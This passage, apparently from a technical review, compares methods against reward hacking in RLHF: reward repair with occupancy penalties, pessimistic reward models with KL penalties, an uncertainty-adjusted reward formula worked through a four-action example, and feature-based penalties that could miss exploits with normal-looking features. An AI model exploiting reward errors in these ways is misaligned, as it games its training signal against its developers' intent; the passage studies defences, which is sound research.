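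Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested reward repair with an added occupancy penalty, using PBRR's loss and, like PBRR, comparing the agent with the reference policy. This version needed more comparisons than PBRR in every environment except traffic. In a similar experiment with the standard preference loss, replacing the reference with the latest policy after each round didn't help much. The penalty probably slows repair because an agent kept near the reference shows fewer exploits, so people have fewer chances to correct them. The researchers also appear to have chosen the penalty's weight for the unrepaired proxy. That weight may be too heavy once the worst errors are gone, and they did not test one that shrank as the reward improved.

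For pessimistic reward models, adding the KL penalty reduced the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of too much pessimism, since the reward model and the penalty both discourage unfamiliar answers. They tested only one penalty weight, so the result shows that this penalty was too strong but doesn't show that a weaker one would be.

Theory suggests a way to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider a reward model that gives a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. They show that a pessimistic agent with a KL penalty of weight β should replace the uncertain reward r with

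−β ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

The adjusted reward approaches the average reward for large β and the worst case for small β, so the correction becomes more cautious as the penalty loosens. Suppose that, in the original four-action example, the reward model has no uncertainty about A, B and C but gives D a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. At β = 1, D's adjusted reward is −17.7, and the agent earns a true reward of 2.06, compared with −15.4 when the model gives D a 100% chance of being worth 10. At β = 0.2, the agent picks C 98% of the time and earns 2.98.

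The improvement comes entirely from the 10% probability the model gives to D not being worth 10. If that probability were zero, the adjusted reward would also be 10, and only the penalty would hold the agent back. A penalty on departures from the demonstrator's behaviour applies even if nobody suspects that D's reward is wrong, which is the main reason to keep one alongside a corrected reward when some errors may have gone unnoticed.

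Another option is to measure closeness using the reward model's internal features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a pessimistic objective that subtracts more from an answer's reward the more its features differ from those typical of the supervised model's answers. The penalty is small for a harmless change of wording that barely affects those features, but it would also be small for an exploit whose features look normal.

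Nobody has reported such a test for the other two methods. Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularisation only without a KL penalty, and Rita and colleagues used the demonstrations' reward in place of one. Both combinations look promising because their parts address different failures. A KL penalty could discourage a broad, flat exploit that the demonstrator rarely uses, which gradient regularisation would miss. It could also discourage strange answers that happen to earn the same reward as a demonstration. The penalty would not have shortened the summaries, because the starting model was already too wordy.
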